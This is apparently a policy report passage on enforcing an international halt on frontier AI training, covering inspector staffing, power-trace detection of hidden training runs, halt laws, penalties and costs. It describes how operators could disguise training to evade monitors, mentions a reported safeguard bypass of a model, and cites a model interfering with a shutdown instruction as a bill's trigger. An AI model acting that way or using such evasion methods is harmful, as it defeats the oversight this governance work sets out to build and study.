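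The inspectors then return unannounced. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. If inspectors visit at random, once a week on average, the chance that at least one visit falls during that run is 98 percent. A cluster of a million H100s needs only about three days, which lowers the chance to 35 percent. Surprise visits are therefore a weak check on the largest sites, which need either permanent inspectors or equipment that reports continuously.

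Some findings will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that escalate from asking for clarification, to a focused investigation, to more intrusive checks, and finally to switching clusters off while the investigation continues. They reserve the shutdown for extreme emergencies because of its economic cost. During a halt, the shutdown should probably come first at the largest sites. If nobody can explain why a million chips are running, a few days of correspondence would give a training run enough time to finish.

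### How many inspectors

Staffing one inspector's post day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and one person covers about 40 of them, or fewer after holidays, sickness and training. Two posts at each of 100 sites, close to the 99 on Epoch AI's list, would take about 1,000 inspectors.

Scher and colleagues expect something close to this at first. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips could replace some of their visits.

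Nuclear inspection uses far fewer people. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites in 190 states. The year before, its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per site per year and nearly five days per verification. On an average day, the agency had about 38 inspectors at nuclear sites worldwide, while two permanent posts at each of 99 data centres would need 198 people on duty at all times.

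The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's arrangement falls between these two. It stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant, but they mostly work ordinary hours. The table applies each pattern to 99 data centres. In the visiting patterns, each inspector spends 100 days a year at sites and the rest travelling, training and writing reports.

| Pattern | Inspector-days on site per year | Inspectors needed |
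|---|---|---|
| IAEA average of 11 days per site | 1,100 | 11 |
| Monthly visits of five inspector-days | 5,900 | 60 |
| Two resident inspectors per site, ordinary hours | 44,000 | 200 |
| Weekly visits of five inspector-days | 26,000 | 260 |
| Two posts per site, day and night | 217,000 | 990 |

The right inspection schedule depends on how fast a violation can do harm. The IAEA aims to detect within one month whether a state has diverted enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and this goal determines how often inspectors must check the stocks. In 2025 the agency told Iran that such a check was overdue (IAEA, 2025). A month is also about right for a site with 100,000 H100s, but it is ten times too long for a site with a million.

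It would make sense to inspect larger sites more closely. If 25 sites now have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, keeping two inspectors at each around the clock takes 250 people, and monthly visits to the other 74 take about 45 more. These roughly 300 inspectors could do the job nearly as well as the 1,000 needed to staff every site continuously, as long as the smaller sites remain too slow to finish a dangerous training run between visits.

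If the first count at a site takes ten people three days once the halt is triggered, counting all 99 sites would take nearly 3,000 inspector-days, or ten days for 300 inspectors. They would have to start with the largest sites and rely on remote meter readings for the rest. The 99 sites hold only about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, so a worldwide halt would need more inspectors as more sites were added to the register.

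Existing offices are far smaller than this. The AI institutes in the United States and Britain test models, which is different work from counting chips and reading meters, and the EU's AI Office mainly supervises developers' compliance. BIS, the US export control bureau, has provided for on-site reviews abroad, but it expected only about ten applicants.

No government has recruited data-centre inspectors, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. Candidates would need background checks, because they would see valuable trade secrets. They would then have to learn how the servers, power systems and seals work, and make supervised visits before leading a team. A year from advertising the jobs to the first independent inspection seems a reasonable planning figure. A state could shorten that time by borrowing nuclear inspectors or hiring data-centre technicians, although a technician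 might have to inspect a former employer.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It describes inspectors who work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them about their work and examine hardware by hand, which would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. Inspectors already use these methods at banks and nuclear plants. But the methods require trained people, and a government that waits for the political decision before recruiting won't have any.

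### Six layers of monitoring

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to check AI computing that would work even against a state determined to cheat. They divide the problem into four questions:

- Has the operator described its computing truthfully?
- Does the computing it described follow the rules?
- Are its known data centres also doing work that it did not declare?
- Does it have hidden data centres?

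A regime is about as reliable as its weakest answer, because a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. A blunt halt makes the first three questions easy, since no work is allowed and the chips should be off, but the fourth is still as hard. A selective halt on training falls in between. Baker and colleagues point out that for a ban on certain AI development, inspectors can skip most of the detail about other uses if they can establish how much computing went to development.

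They group the possible answers into six layers, each of which could in principle address all four questions by itself. Their grades date from July 2025.

| Layer | What it observes | How ready it was | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code, models and data on each chip | Present in some chips, but probably hackable | Better designs, and perhaps new chips |
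| Network taps | Data passing between servers or chips | Methods incomplete | Tap hardware and a way to analyse the data |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Methods incomplete | Sensors, and secure computers to analyse readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Ready | Protected channels and rewards |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | Ready | Interviewers and an agreed scope |
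| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | In use already | Little or no cooperation from the operator |

Features inside the chips would reveal the most. A chip could sign a record of which code and data produced a model, and secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could stop the operator from deleting the record. But the inspected state may control the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the building where the chip is installed. Baker and colleagues note that lone researchers have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features, and that some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture. If such a flaw made it necessary to replace 4 million H100s, the new chips would cost about $120 billion.

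Network taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can examine. Inspectors would also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a computer they trust and check that the results match. They would then use the sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. The simplest way to calculate the chip-hours accounted for is to divide the declared operations by the operations a chip completes in an hour.

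Suppose an operator of 100,000 H100s declares 2 × 10^24 operations in a day. That work would take 1.4 million of the 2.4 million available chip-hours at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, but only 1.1 million at 50 percent. Inspectors who assume 40 percent when the chips achieved 50 could overlook the work of more than 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend sensors mainly where some undeclared computing is tolerable.

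The layers that depend on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a secret run on that scale would have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest having companies routinely send staff to a building the inspectors control, so that the employer can't tell which of them reported something. How well this works depends on how loyal the staff are and how many people a violation requires, a number that could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

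Baker and colleagues don't say how many months each layer would take. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs purpose-built devices in data centres and a separate facility, verified by both sides, where computers can check confidential records without exposing them. Scher and colleagues estimated two to five years for monitoring inside chips. A state that had prepared only on paper could therefore use interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence and ordinary electricity meters on the day the halt was triggered, but it would have no proven way to look inside a working cluster.

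### Telling training from inference

During training, chips calculate hard for a moment, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because customers' requests arrive at random. Instruments outside the chips can detect the difference, and researchers made considerable progress with them in 2026.

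*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found no study that measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. By the end of November there were at least two. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the idea of monitoring a whole data centre's supply with a meter. Their software tracks the rhythm in the power draw as it drifts, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. When a site claimed to be doing inference but made no effort to disguise its training, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter only has to take two readings a second.

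A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at a 1 percent false-alarm rate each site would produce about three false alarms a day, and 99 sites would produce nearly 300. If inspectors instead watched for a whole day before deciding, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent a day, 99 sites would produce one false alarm roughly every ten days, which even a small inspectorate could follow up. At that setting the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found.

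In small-scale tests, that disguise also raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. A run that should take 29 days would take 8 to 15 weeks, giving inspectors much more time to notice it.

All the power readings in that study came from a simulation. The meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other software with a similar cycle can set it off. Somebody has to test it on a real data centre before officials rely on it.

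In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Two other 2026 studies that he describes, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. The software reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but did much worse against some disguises absent from those examples. Kimpson instead gave his software only recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different.

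The detector caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, and usually did so within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held for every chip, a cluster of 100,000 would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together. This is acceptable for a halt on large runs, which use thousands of chips at once.

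The method depends on good recordings of permitted work, made on the operator's own chips. If a recording is incomplete or the operator has interfered with it, the monitor may raise constant alarms or, worse, miss training with no sign of a fault. So inspectors have to supervise the recording and periodically test the monitor by running training themselves. Ideally they would record this baseline before activation, while a visit to do so is routine. If they haven't, they could record each customer service as it restarts after a blunt halt.

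### Evidence the operator can keep

Network traffic can reveal a great deal about how a model works, whereas power meter readings reveal little. A tap on one server's connections could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, by Baker and colleagues' figures, so it would have to record random samples rather than all of the traffic.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a way to keep those samples secret. The operator stores them, and the inspectors receive only signed hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. If anyone later alters the data, the code no longer matches. Inspectors can then choose records at random and have the operator load them into a secure computer, which reports only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*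 (2026) proposes a device for collecting traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Neither design is a working inspection system yet, and the device would not reveal undeclared clusters.

These records are better suited to checking compliance during a long halt than to stopping a run on the first day. A challenge made a week later can prove that an operator cheated, but by then the operator may have finished training the model.

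### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes need to inspect the other's territory. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

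Daley argues that no scientist had calculated either number, and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Suppose a year brought 50 suspicious tremors and one was a secret test. Seven visits chosen at random would find it 14 percent of the time, and three would find it 6 percent. Seismology can't settle whether a 14 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a cheat.

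He expects the same argument over AI, made worse by a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. Its rivals then have more doubt about whether it is complying and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can spot a secret training run may also reveal how a laboratory schedules its experiments. Opponents of an agreement can also treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

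This is a strong reason to settle access before a dormant halt is triggered, including how many visits inspectors may make, what they may measure and what they may take away. If two governments began negotiating these terms on the day of activation, they could lose more time in the first meeting than the halt can tolerate. Daley wants states, companies and independent scientists to start testing monitoring systems together before negotiating positions become fixed. He cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system, though he says AI would need much shorter cycles.

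Waiting for a crisis may not get inspectors admitted, even if frightened governments make concessions that comfortable ones refuse. Baker and colleagues mention the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe threat can produce quick cooperation between rivals, and fear of nuclear war did help bring about a treaty. But the dispute over three inspections or seven came only months after the crisis, and that fear wasn't enough to get inspectors across the border.

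Negotiators could make the argument easier by agreeing on a rule instead of a number. For instance, inspectors could visit each site often enough that it could not perform more than 10^25 operations between visits. They would then visit a cluster of 10,000 H100s about once a month and one of 100,000 about every three days, while a site with a million would need permanent monitoring. Visits would become more frequent as sites grew, without new negotiations. States would still disagree about whether 10^25 was the right limit, but they could debate it while no dangerous run was under way.

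## Powers to order a halt and penalties for defying it

An inspector who finds a million chips still running after the halt is triggered can do nothing about them unless someone with legal authority has ordered the operator to stop. A legislature that waited until then to draft that authority would need weeks at best.

The law needs to name the official who signs the order, and a deputy in case that official can't be reached. It also needs to make the order binding on both the owner of the chips and the developer using them. At the Abilene data center, where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, Oracle could rent the chips to another developer if the order bound only OpenAI, and OpenAI could resume its run elsewhere if the order bound only Oracle.

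The order should bind as soon as the site's duty officer receives it, with a deadline in hours. A developer needs some way to appeal, because officials can be wrong, but the appeal can't suspend the order. If a run is 14 hours from finishing and a judge suspends the order for one day, the run could finish before the case is decided. If the developer refuses to comply, officials need the right to disconnect the site, since a fine that arrives months later would come too late to stop the run.

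### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest recent example of a halt order came in June 2026, and it probably relied on a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter told it to cut off access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

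The government did not publish the letter, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Act allows Commerce to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters with Chinese customers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The order could reach people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export (a "deemed export").

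On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic obeyed it, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a developer refused. The order was aimed only at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups. A selective halt on training also risks stopping more than it targets.

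The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could reproduce that demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can't weigh it against the government's reasoning, because the letter gave no details and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process. A dormant halt law could at least require a written finding with each order for a court to examine on appeal.

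Cutting off access to a model is easier than stopping training. The company controls the servers that customers use to reach a model, and any customer can confirm that the model is unavailable by trying to use it. A training run has no customers, so outsiders need meters or inspectors to know that it has stopped. The June order, as Anthropic described it, left American staff free to train new models. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations in 18 days without breaching the order.

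Export law gives officials little help in going further, because a training run on American chips with American staff exports nothing. Commerce might be able to keep foreign engineers away from a model in training, which would slow a company that employed many of them, but their colleagues could finish the run. The government's other intervention that summer also concerned release. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

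### Four attempts to write the power down

Three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a purpose-built power. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that they complained Commerce had been forced to use export law "awkwardly".

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, or shut it down altogether. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model down, reducing its share of the company's chips, or moving customers to an earlier version.

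The secretary could order a company to use these switches after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to respond in proportion to the incident and, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights, warn users and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check, inspecting the site if necessary. The bill sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself.

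The bill's appeal procedure is close to what a halt needs. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to decide. The order remains in force in the meantime, and if the secretary doesn't respond, the request is refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. But the bill doesn't bar the court from suspending the order while it hears the case, and a developer in the middle of an expensive run would ask it to.

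The power is much less suitable for stopping training. The listed actions all concern finished models and the people who use them, although a lawyer might argue that "shut down" covers a model still in training. The secretary must also wait for an incident, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction or causing at least ten deaths. An alarming test result would not be enough, because the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began during a test, so the exclusion could cover it too.

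Unreleased models are another gap, because the bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also covers only systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations, and the number of operations rises as computing gets cheaper.

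The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, would impose a pause without an official having to order it. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

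A dormant obligation lets training continue while the state builds its enforcement machinery. This bill would instead stop training until the machinery exists, which in theory deals with the lead time. In practice, the department would have the fewest inspectors in its first months, when the pause would depend on them most.

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, along with systems that show signs of leading to it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Keeping a model would become illegal as soon as it showed that capacity, without any official having to act. But the sponsors' press release describes today's models as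 able to automate research, so the ban could apply to the leading companies' products from its first day. It would also give developers a reason to avoid tests that might make their own models illegal.

The ban on possession conflicts with the Kill Switch Act, which would order companies to preserve the weights. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, proposes that the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. When a halt might be a false alarm, sealing the weights under official control is better, because officials can still destroy them later.

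Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 2938, contains no power to stop training. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model. The bill covers developers from the moment they take steps to start a training run, so officials could collect evidence long before a model's release to help them judge whether the trigger for a halt had been met. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but a halt obligation might have to remain in place for longer than that before it is triggered.

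Of the four powers, only the one in Article IV of the MIRI draft treaty is written specifically to pause training. The treaty's agency can order a pause before any accident happens if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause can cover one training run or a whole class of them, and it lasts until the agency judges them safe. A state that discovers a run above the treaty's limits must report and halt it, and only the agency can let the run resume.

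The article doesn't specify how quickly a paused run must stop or how anyone can appeal against a pause. States can appeal only if the agency takes too long to approve a run. The agency's orders bind only states, so each government would still need its own law to bind companies. The Kill Switch Act would be a good starting point for such a law if Congress extended it to training and let the secretary act on test results.

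| Text | Who orders the stop | Condition | What has to stop | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article IV | The treaty's agency | Worrying capabilities or behaviour | A training run or a class of runs | None in the article |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | Running a model, or access to it | Up to $20 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody, as the ban applies by itself | Enactment, or a precursor trait | Development, possession, funding and deployment | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution |
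| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Nobody | Refusal to take part in testing | Release of the model | At least $1 million a day |

None of these texts is in force. S. 2938 has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025, but the Office of Sen. Blackburn has included a programme of the same name in a broader AI proposal. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass his bill this year, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the superintelligence ban as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar has said a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

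### When a fine deters

A company deciding whether to defy a halt will compare what it could gain with what it expects to lose. Its expected loss is the fine multiplied by p, the chance that the state detects and punishes the violation. To deter a company that could gain G, the fine must therefore exceed G / p.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. A fine of $1 million, the most that several state laws allow for a first violation, equals about eight minutes of revenue.

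Suppose finishing a prohibited run is worth $1 billion to a developer. The figure is a guess, and a lead of several months over every rival could be worth far more. Weekly surprise inspections would have a 98 percent chance of detecting the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s and a 35 percent chance of detecting the three-day run on a million. If the state always punishes what it detects, the fine must exceed $1.02 billion to deter the slower run and about $2.9 billion to deter the faster one. The table shows the expected cost of three kinds of fine.

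| Fine | 29-day run, 98% chance | 3-day run, 35% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation | $1 million | $0.35 million |
| $20 million a day, as in the Kill Switch Act | $570 million | $21 million |
| 3% of annual turnover, at Anthropic's third-quarter rate ($2 billion) | $2 billion | $710 million |

Only the fine based on turnover deters a company, and only from the slower run. The daily fine costs a company least on the fastest clusters, which are the most important to stop. At $2 per H100-hour, the computing for either run would cost about $140 million. The maximum fine for the faster run, $60 million, would increase that bill by less than half.

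A fine based on turnover is better, but it can lag behind a fast-growing company's revenue. The EU's AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and a fine of 3 percent of annual turnover at that rate would be about $170 million. A halt law could base the fine on turnover in the most recent quarter, or on a multiple of the run's computing cost, which officials can estimate from the register.

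A company can't pay more than it owns, so even a huge fine may not deter one that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind. Fines are also slow, because the Kill Switch Act requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the secretary can impose one. That is fair to the company but leaves it plenty of time to finish a three-day run. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order backed by the threat of contempt might work faster. Permanent inspectors at the largest sites would do more than fines or court orders, because they raise p to nearly 1 and can call for the power to be cut during the run.

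### Prison, dissolution and lost chips

The superintelligence ban provides for up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A small chance of prison may deter a chief executive more than a large fine on the company, because shareholders can pay the fine but the executive would have to serve the sentence. It may deter the engineers the training run depends on even more, because they would share little of the profit.

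Prosecutors, however, have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. That would be fairly easy if an executive had received a written halt order and kept the chips running, but much harder if the crime were possessing a model that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason points out that the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so an engineer might face prison for misjudging a vague definition. This could also make staff afraid to report violations they had played some part in. A halt law would do better to reserve prison for knowingly defying an order, and to protect employees who report violations.

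Under the sponsors' summary, companies could also face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. This is the largest penalty on paper, but a government might never use it. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew in June, and dissolving such a company would disrupt far more than its training. If executives see only a 1 percent chance that the government would dissolve their company, they will discount the threat by 99 percent. When dissolving a company, the state would also have to take custody of its chips and weights, or a buyer could use them to finish the training run.

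Suspending a data centre's licence is a more believable threat, because officials can do it to one site and reverse it later. Cutting off new chips works too slowly to stop a run in progress, but it matters more as a halt goes on. A state could therefore rely on disconnection and prison in the first days, and on licence suspensions, fines based on turnover and chip cut-offs after that.

### Enforcement in China

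American companies will be reluctant to obey a halt if they expect Chinese companies to ignore theirs. Some treaty proposals would have national regulators enforce the halt, independently of politicians and with powers to shut down training runs and dissolve companies. China has no such regulators. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities, so strictness varies over time and from company to company.

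The Chinese state has the power to stop a company. In 2020 the securities regulator blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. If the leadership wanted to stop a training run, a Chinese developer would probably be less able to resist than an American one, which could go to court. It is less clear whether the leadership would want a halt, and whether its orders would be obeyed everywhere.

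Local governments might undermine a halt because their officials gain from the economic growth and prestige that an AI company or a large data centre brings. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled air-quality monitors and delayed enforcement. Officials protecting a local AI company could similarly disable its power meters or under-report its electricity use. Enforcement in China improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. A halt would need such teams from the first day, because a state can't spend years finding out which provinces are cheating.

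China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. IAEA inspectors work there alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Neither Chinese body is independent of the Party, yet the arrangement provides competent technical checks under a treaty. Outsiders may therefore not need an independent Chinese regulator if they can take their own measurements.

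The comparison has a weakness, though. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civil plants to open to the IAEA and gives up nothing military by doing so. An AI halt would have to cover every large cluster, including those the government values most. If the leadership decided to cheat, honest inspectors at the declared sites would not prevent it. The threat of losing foreign chips would also deter China less as its own chipmakers improved.

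Chinese negotiators could raise similar doubts about the United States. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under an unpublished order and didn't explain why it had singled the company out. Just Security notes that the Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was targeting the company. A halt order that applied to every cluster above a published size would make it harder for either government to spare or punish particular companies.

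## What standing machinery costs and how it decays

A legal power to order a halt costs almost nothing to keep, but the people and equipment needed to enforce it cost money every year, even if the halt is never triggered. No government runs such machinery yet, so any budget for it has to start from assumptions.

The estimate below covers 100 large sites, about as many as Epoch AI lists. Each employee costs $300,000 a year, including travel, training, background checks and office space. The sites hold 9.3 million H100-equivalents, 46 percent of those sold through 2025. An H100 rents for $2 an hour.

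| Part | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 100 staff, plus $20 million for software and satellite images | $50 million |
| Licensing | 150 staff | $45 million |
| Inspectors | 1,000 staff, enough for two posts per site day and night | $300 million |
| Equipment | $5 million per site, replaced every five years, plus 10% a year for upkeep | $150 million |
| Audits of compute accounts | 15 developers at $5 million each | $75 million |
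| Firms' own staff | 10 people per site, five of them to keep a duty officer on call at all hours | $300 million |
| Shutdown drills | A tenth of the chips off for eight hours, twice a year | $30 million |
| **Total** | | **$950 million** |

The figure of $300,000 per employee may be low. The Selective Service System, the American agency that keeps a list of men for a possible military draft, requests $32.3 million and 101 full-time staff in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), or about $320,000 per employee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges companies roughly $300 per hour of staff time, which comes to $450,000 over 1,500 working hours. At that rate, the 1,250 public employees in the table would cost about $190 million more than they would at $300,000 each.

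The equipment figure is the weakest, because nobody has priced a full set of monitoring devices for a data centre. If each site needed $50 million of equipment instead of $5 million, the total would rise to $2.3 billion. Keeping 300 permanent inspectors and training 700 reservists for two weeks a year, at $10,000 per reservist, would cut the original total to about $750 million.

Even the higher figures are small for this industry. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and the $950 million is 1.4 percent of that. Renting all the AI chips sold through 2025 would cost about $350 billion a year, and the machinery would cost less than 0.3 percent of that.

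Mistakenly switching off the 100 sites for a day would waste about $450 million of computing at rental prices, nearly half the yearly cost of the machinery, not counting customers' losses. If better monitoring prevented one mistaken halt lasting just over two days, the savings would pay for the whole system for a year.

### Who could pay

Firms would pay for their own staff, auditors and drills, which leaves $545 million for the state to pay. It could recover that money from the companies it licenses, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget this way, apart from some excluded activities. The NRC bills by the hour for work on a particular plant, such as an inspection or a licence review. An annual fee, recently a little over $5 million for each operating power reactor, covers most of the rest.

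The public share of the AI estimate comes to about the same, $5.45 million per site. A flat fee would be unfair because the largest sites have many times the computing power of the smallest and need more inspection. A fee based on capacity would be about $59 a year for each H100-equivalent, so a site with a million would pay $59 million and one with 50,000 would pay $2.9 million. An H100 rented out all year earns about $17,500, so the fee is unlikely to determine whether anyone builds a data centre.

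Charging AI companies fees has an advantage when inspectors may not be needed for years, because taxpayers don't have to pay for staff whom many of them consider unnecessary. But Congress still decides each year how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may spend, fees or not, and it could cut an AI inspectorate's budget even if the companies were willing to pay.

A halt would also reduce licensees' income just when inspectors had the most work. To prepare for that, a state could collect a little extra while AI companies are earning well and hold six months of public costs, about $270 million, in reserve. The law would need to let officials spend the reserve as soon as the halt is triggered.

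The American draft shows why that permission matters. Selective Service's 2027 budget request includes a clause forbidding the agency to spend any of the money on inducting people into the armed forces. The money keeps the draft ready, but Congress would have to provide more before anyone could be drafted.

### A monitoring network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force. All 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. A preparatory organisation in Vienna has nevertheless spent almost three decades building the treaty's network for detecting nuclear explosions underground, underwater and in the air.

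The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) had certified 293 of its 321 planned monitoring stations by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had 325 staff and a budget of $139.3 million, or roughly $475,000 per certified station. Its funding is the best evidence that states will pay for machinery whose main legal obligation is not yet in force, and keep paying after their initial enthusiasm fades.

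By the end of 2025, though, states had paid about 84 percent of that year's dues, down from more than 93 percent a year earlier. If the dues matched the budget, about $22 million was unpaid. The 2026 budget is the same as the one for 2025, so at 3 percent inflation it would buy about $4 million less.

Meanwhile the equipment is wearing out. In 2025 CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate certified stations and carried out maintenance or technical support at more than 130. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. It had saved money by running major equipment beyond its planned life, but says this can't continue. The treaty makes host countries pay for the upkeep of supporting earthquake stations, and several developing countries have struggled to do so. The European Union and a few individual states have helped to keep those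 stations running.

The network has survived partly because people use it for other things. Twenty-two states have agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings, which may matter even to a state that would never pay to detect nuclear tests. Scientists also use the data to study marine life and the climate.

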